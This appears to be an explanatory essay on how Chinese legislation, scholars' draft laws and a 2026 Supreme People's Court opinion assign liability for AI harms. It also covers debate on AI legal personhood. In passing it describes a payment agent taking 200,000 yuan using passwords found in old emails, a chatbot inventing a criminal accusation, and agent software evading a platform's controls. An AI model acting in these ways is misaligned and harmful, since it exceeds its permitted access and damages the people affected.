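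Lawmakers have moved faster on self-driving cars. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee received a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law for its first reading, with a separate chapter on these cars. Liu Xi (2026) explains in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* that, under the chapter's main rule, the authorities deal with the manufacturer or importer if a car breaks traffic law while its self-driving function is on. If the function is off, or the car only has driver assistance, the ordinary rules apply. The main rule covers traffic violations and not compensation, but it deals with a car that has no human driver without making the car a legal subject.

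### The scholars' drafts of 2024

Two groups of scholars have written unofficial drafts of a general AI law. China University of Political Science and Law and six other universities produced the AI Law (学者建议稿). A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced the Model AI Law 2.0 (示范法 2.0), whose first version, from August 2023, is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023).

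In Yang Jianjun and colleagues' collection, Zhang Linghan describes the AI Law and Zhou Hui describes the Model Law. Both describe duties for the people who make, supply and use AI, and neither mentions any legal status for AI.

The AI Law places the heaviest duties on developers and providers of "critical AI", who must assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies. Critical AI covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, liberty or dignity, and foundation models (general models that others build on) above a certain level of capability. A company that builds a product on another company's foundation model is liable, although the model's provider still owes a suitable duty of care. Developers, providers and users who follow the rules could escape administrative and criminal liability. Zhang doesn't extend this exemption to civil liability, so an injured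 person could presumably still sue.

The Model Law requires a company to get a licence before developing or providing anything on a "negative list" of risky activities. A provider of other AI only has to register once it has enough users, and pure research and development needs no registration. Companies that exercised due care could avoid liability, and those that release AI as free, open-source software could have their liability reduced or removed.

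Zhou uses the 2017 plan's phrase "legal subjects of AI" (人工智能法律主体) for people and organisations, dividing them into developers, providers and users. This doesn't prove what the State Council meant by the phrase seven years earlier, but it shows that a Chinese lawyer can use it without having machine personality in mind.

Another contributor, Han Xuzhi, defends this approach by arguing that law can regulate human conduct but not a technology, so an AI law should govern the development, supply and use of AI products and services. Guo Shaofei, who wants to make AI an "electronic person", would reply that an autonomous system's acts are its own conduct, so Han's argument assumes the point in dispute.

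### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, an opinion of 24 articles on how to decide AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a policy document, not a statute or a formal judicial interpretation. Such opinions carry considerable weight with lower courts but do not create new law, so the court couldn't have used this one to add AI to the list of legal subjects.

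Under Article 3, an injured person must prove fault unless a statute presumes it or imposes liability without it. In deciding whether there was fault, judges must consider the setting in which the AI operated, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how serious and widespread the risk was. They must also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

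Autonomy could count for or against a defendant. A user has less control over a highly autonomous system and so may be less at fault when it does something unexpected. But a company that releases such a system knows that nobody will check each step, which is a reason to expect the company to take more precautions. Article 3 doesn't settle how much weight judges should give to either point.

According to Zhao, the court chose fault liability because heavier liability might discourage innovation while the industry is young. Under this default rule, a victim gets no compensation if a system causes harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

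The main exception is for AI in physical form. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that product liability covers products such as self-driving cars, which can directly injure people or damage property. To decide whether an AI product is defective, judges consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how much control the user has over it. Generative AI, which mainly produces digital information, normally falls under fault liability, even in risky uses such as medicine and finance, where the provider owes a higher duty of care.

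The distinction is harder to apply to software that acts. The payment agent that took 200,000 yuan from a supplier's account has no physical form, but it does more than produce information. In Sun Haoliang's view, fault liability would probably apply. To get damages from the developer, the supplier would have to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps in letting the agent use any password it found in old emails.

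The court doesn't discuss whether AI could be a legal subject. The opening articles of its opinion divide liability among developers, providers, users and similar parties, and Zhao concludes that the opinion does not treat AI as a responsible legal actor. The court deliberately left some disputed questions open, but legal personality is not among the examples it has given, which are copyright in AI output and the use of copyrighted works in training. Its silence is therefore not a ruling against legal personality for AI, and may only mean that no case has required the court to decide the question.

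Copyright law comes closer to an answer. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) includes a case in which a man named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman. Another internet user, Liu, cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. The court held that Li's choice of prompts and settings made the picture an original work. It also noted that under the Copyright Law only human beings, legal persons and unincorporated organisations can be authors, which rules out the model. The opinion of 2026 contains a similar rule for patents. According to the court newspaper's summary, *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a human being who makes a creative contribution to an invention with AI's help is the inventor. These rules follow from the wording of statutes and don't depend on whether a machine can think.

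### When a self-driving car injures someone

Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. According to the court's own commentary, which An Ranran (2026) quotes in *读懂最高法新规*, the judge first applies ordinary traffic accident law to divide responsibility between the parties to the accident, such as the pedestrian and the car's side. The judge then looks at the cause to decide who on the car's side finally pays. If the software failed to recognise the pedestrian and this amounts to a defect, the pedestrian can claim from the manufacturer or seller. If the operator had ignored a warning about a broken sensor, it could be liable for its own fault.

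When a car that only assists its driver crashes because of both a defect and the driver's carelessness, an injured pedestrian can sue the driver and the manufacturer together. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the judge can't determine the shares. If the loss is 1 million yuan and the defect accounts for 60 percent of the harm, the manufacturer owes 600,000 yuan and the driver 400,000. The commentary presents this as especially helpful when the driver has no money and the insurance is too small. But the manufacturer doesn't have to cover the driver's share, so up to 400,000 yuan could still go unpaid.

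Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes this in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) as liability "shared by human and machine" (人机共担). The phrase is misleading if taken literally, because the manufacturer or seller pays the machine's share.

The opinion has no matching rule for fully self-driving cars. Zhang Li, dean of law at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that this is mainly because such a car has no driver whose fault could combine with the defect. Zhang doesn't rule out some liability for passengers who fail to supervise the car, but thinks there are too few of these cars on the road to settle the matter.

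Proof may be the pedestrian's biggest problem, since the manufacturer holds the driving data. Courts can order manufacturers, sellers and operators to produce complete records. Sun Haoliang explains that if a party that controls electronic data refuses to produce it without good reason, the judge may presume that the other side's claim is true. This matters when the assistance system switches itself off a second before a crash. Liu Xi suggests that the opinion may stop manufacturers from using such a handover to the driver to avoid liability. But the opinion doesn't make every late handover a defect, so the pedestrian would still need the records to show that the system should have reacted earlier.

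Drivers can't shift criminal responsibility to a driver-assistance system either. In September 2025 a drunk man surnamed Wang used a device that defeats the system's monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. A court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. The Supreme People's Court has made this a guiding case for the rule that the system does not replace the human driver.

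### When a chatbot's false answer causes a loss

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a general-purpose chatbot for the deadline of a local subsidy and loses 50,000 yuan because the chatbot gives a date that is a week too late. The claim falls under Article 3 of the opinion. Article 7, on generative AI, does not apply because it deals with output that violates someone's reputation, privacy or other personal rights.

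The wrong date alone doesn't prove fault. The provider could show that it warned users about errors and used reasonable methods to reduce them, and that the shopkeeper could easily have checked the government's website. On these facts the shopkeeper would probably lose. The claim would be stronger if the provider had marketed the chatbot as a reliable guide to subsidies, or had known about the wrong date and failed to correct it.

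If the chatbot instead tells customers that the shopkeeper has a conviction for fraud, Article 7 does apply. The shopkeeper can send the provider a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider doesn't promptly stop the chatbot from repeating the claim, it is liable for the resulting harm. The rule comes from the Civil Code's procedure for removing users' posts, but Sun Haoliang points out that the shopkeeper needn't supply a web address, because the model generates the claim anew each time.

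Customers may have left before the shopkeeper knew what the chatbot was saying. In *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, Jiang Peishan (2026) reports that the court's adjudication committee would not rule out using Article 1197 of the Civil Code against companies that ignore obvious violations. That article makes an online service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was violating someone's rights and did nothing. In this case no user did anything wrong, so a judge would have to extend the article by analogy. Jiang also mentions two earlier disputes over false AI output. The provider won one, the first case of this kind in China, but lost the other, in which its system had invented a criminal accusation.

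### Agents and the case for a special law

The Guangzhou Internet Court heard an unfair competition case about an AI agent in April 2026. Xie Silin and Zhao Peng (2026), in *当AI开始替你决策，犯错了谁担责？*, report that a technology company had released open-source software that operated other apps on a user's behalf. The software used a phone's accessibility service to imitate a human user and get around a platform's technical controls, and the platform sued. The court ordered the company to stop offering the download, stop using the accessibility permission to evade the controls, and delete its instructions for doing so. It held that such software needs permission from both the user and the platform.

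The order was a *caiding* (裁定), a form Chinese courts use for procedural and interim decisions, so it may not be the final decision in the case. The court directed it at the company, even though users had chosen to run the software. The dispute was about access to a platform, so it gives little indication of who would have to pay if an agent emptied a user's bank account.

Ji Weidong, a legal scholar, wants a special law for AI agents. In *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* (2026), Ji argues that agents are a leap from passive tools to "acting subjects" (行为主体). Ji notes that they remember, choose their own tools and learn from mistakes, and that groups of them can interact in ways nobody can predict from any one agent. An acting subject in this sense is not yet a legal subject. Wu Yisen uses the same Chinese term in criminal law for something that can perform an act without being guilty of it.

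Zhong Chun of Jinan University told Xie and Zhao that there is no need yet for a comprehensive law on agents. Zhong also opposes making agents civil subjects by legal fiction. In Zhong's view, a civil subject must understand the legal meaning of its acts, form an intention that the law can attribute to it, and use its own property to pay for harm it causes. Zhong would divide liability according to each party's control, duty of care, benefit and fault. For instance, users would be liable for telling an agent to break into an account, but not for hidden defects in the model.

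Zhong nevertheless describes the problem that makes Ji's proposal persuasive. When several companies' agents work together, each agent may contribute a small error, and perhaps no company sees the whole process. If no company was careless, the victim gets no compensation under fault liability. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring strict liability or compulsory insurance for the companies involved, so the argument for a special law on agents does not by itself justify making them legal subjects.

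Pan Weijiang, dean of law at Beihang University, argued at a Beijing conference that legal subjects need not be human, because the category mainly serves to settle who is responsible and has no necessary connection with intelligence (Cao Jingrui, *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？*, 2026). However, Pan considers legal personality for AI premature and would for now treat AI as an object, with laws based on product liability and levels of risk.

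In Pan's view, a machine's legal status should depend on whether making it a legal subject would assign responsibility better than existing law does, not on how intelligent it is or whether it has a mind.

Sun Xiaoxia, a professor at Zhejiang University, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Sun argues that legal responsibility usually depends on understanding, judgement and control, so a system that is only good at carrying out tasks is not a full subject of responsibility. Sun would consider limited personhood for highly autonomous AI in future, but only as a way to assign liability and spread risk.

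### Evidence of academic influence

In 2025, the Supreme People's Court set up a group to draft its opinion. Jiang reports that the court consulted academic experts, as well as lower courts, industry and government departments, and studied past cases and foreign law. Jiang doesn't name the academics or mention any discussion of AI personality. According to Shen Weixing, the most contested issue during drafting was whether new rules would hold back technology.

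Some of the court's rules resemble earlier academic proposals. In 2024 Cheng Ying, a researcher at a government-backed institute, proposed a notice-and-removal rule for AI in Yang Jianjun and colleagues' collection, and Article 7 contains a similar rule. But the Civil Code already had such a rule for online platforms, and the court's drafters justified theirs by the similarity between platforms and generative AI, so they could have arrived at it without reading Cheng.

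The court's general approach has much the same effect as Wang Liming's 2018 argument that a robot's creator or manager should be liable under existing law. But a court that has to apply existing law would reach this result whatever it thought of Wang's argument, because the law doesn't recognise AI as a legal subject.

The 2024 drafts are academic work, but Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui don't connect them with the dispute over legal personality. Neither mentions Chen Jinghui, and neither does Jiang in describing how the court prepared its opinion. Their accounts don't link the drafts or the opinion to Chen's argument about the legal point of view or to his 2018 article on AI.
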